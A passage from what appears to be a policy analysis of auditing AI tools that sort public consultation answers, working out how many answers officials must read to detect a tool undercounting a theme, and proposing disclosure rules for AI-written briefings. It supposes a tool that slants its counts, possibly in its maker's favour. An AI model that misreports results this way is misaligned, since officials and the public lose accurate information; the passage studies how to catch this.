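*a* is the share the tool reports (0.27) and *b* is the true share (0.40). The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting the undercount. The result is about 133 answers, or 131 after correcting for there being only 10,000 to sample from.

Smaller undercounts need much larger samples. The reading times below assume four minutes an answer, about ten times as long as the Scottish reviewers took to check Consult's choices:

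| Undercount | Tool reports | Answers to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 points | 27% | about 130 | 9 hours |
| 5 points | 35% | about 890 | 59 hours |
| 2 points | 38% | about 3,840 | 256 hours |

One official could therefore detect the 13-point undercount in little more than a day. Comparing the choices answer by answer would be even faster. If the tool's only mistakes were missed demands for stricter rules, a sample of 70 would have a more than 90% chance of containing at least six. If mistakes were equally likely in either direction, six would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. Ordinary disagreements in both directions would raise the number of answers needed.

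The calculation covers one theme. If officials test 20 themes this way, they should expect about one false alarm even if the tool has no slant. A stricter threshold would solve this, but detecting a 13-point undercount would then take a sample of about 225.

The Department for Transport already has officials read a random sample of answers, but the sample is meant to catch missing themes, not to check the tool's counts. In its example, 120 out of 5,000 answers are enough to be 95% confident that every main theme appears at least once. A theme that 5% of people raised would appear only about six times in that sample, too few to show whether the tool had counted it correctly. The department treats a formal check of the sorting as optional. It publishes its counts with margins of uncertainty calculated by resampling the tool's own results, so if the tool consistently missed demands for stricter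 rules, resampling would reproduce the undercount.

It matters that officials work without seeing the tool's choices, because they may defer to them. The department's tool scored 0.75 against people who had worked independently and 0.93 against people who had corrected its output. Deference may not explain the whole gap, since the two tests used different consultations, but the lower score is the safer guide.

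A random sample of answers would work as well for a consultation on fishing quotas as for one on AI, so a government could require one for every large consultation without having to define AI policy. That would remove much of the need for a separate rule for consultations on AI. It would not help with a confidential briefing, which has no set of answers to sample. For briefings, the most practical clauses would require officials to tell the minister which company's model they used, and to use another company's model when the decision mainly affects the first company.
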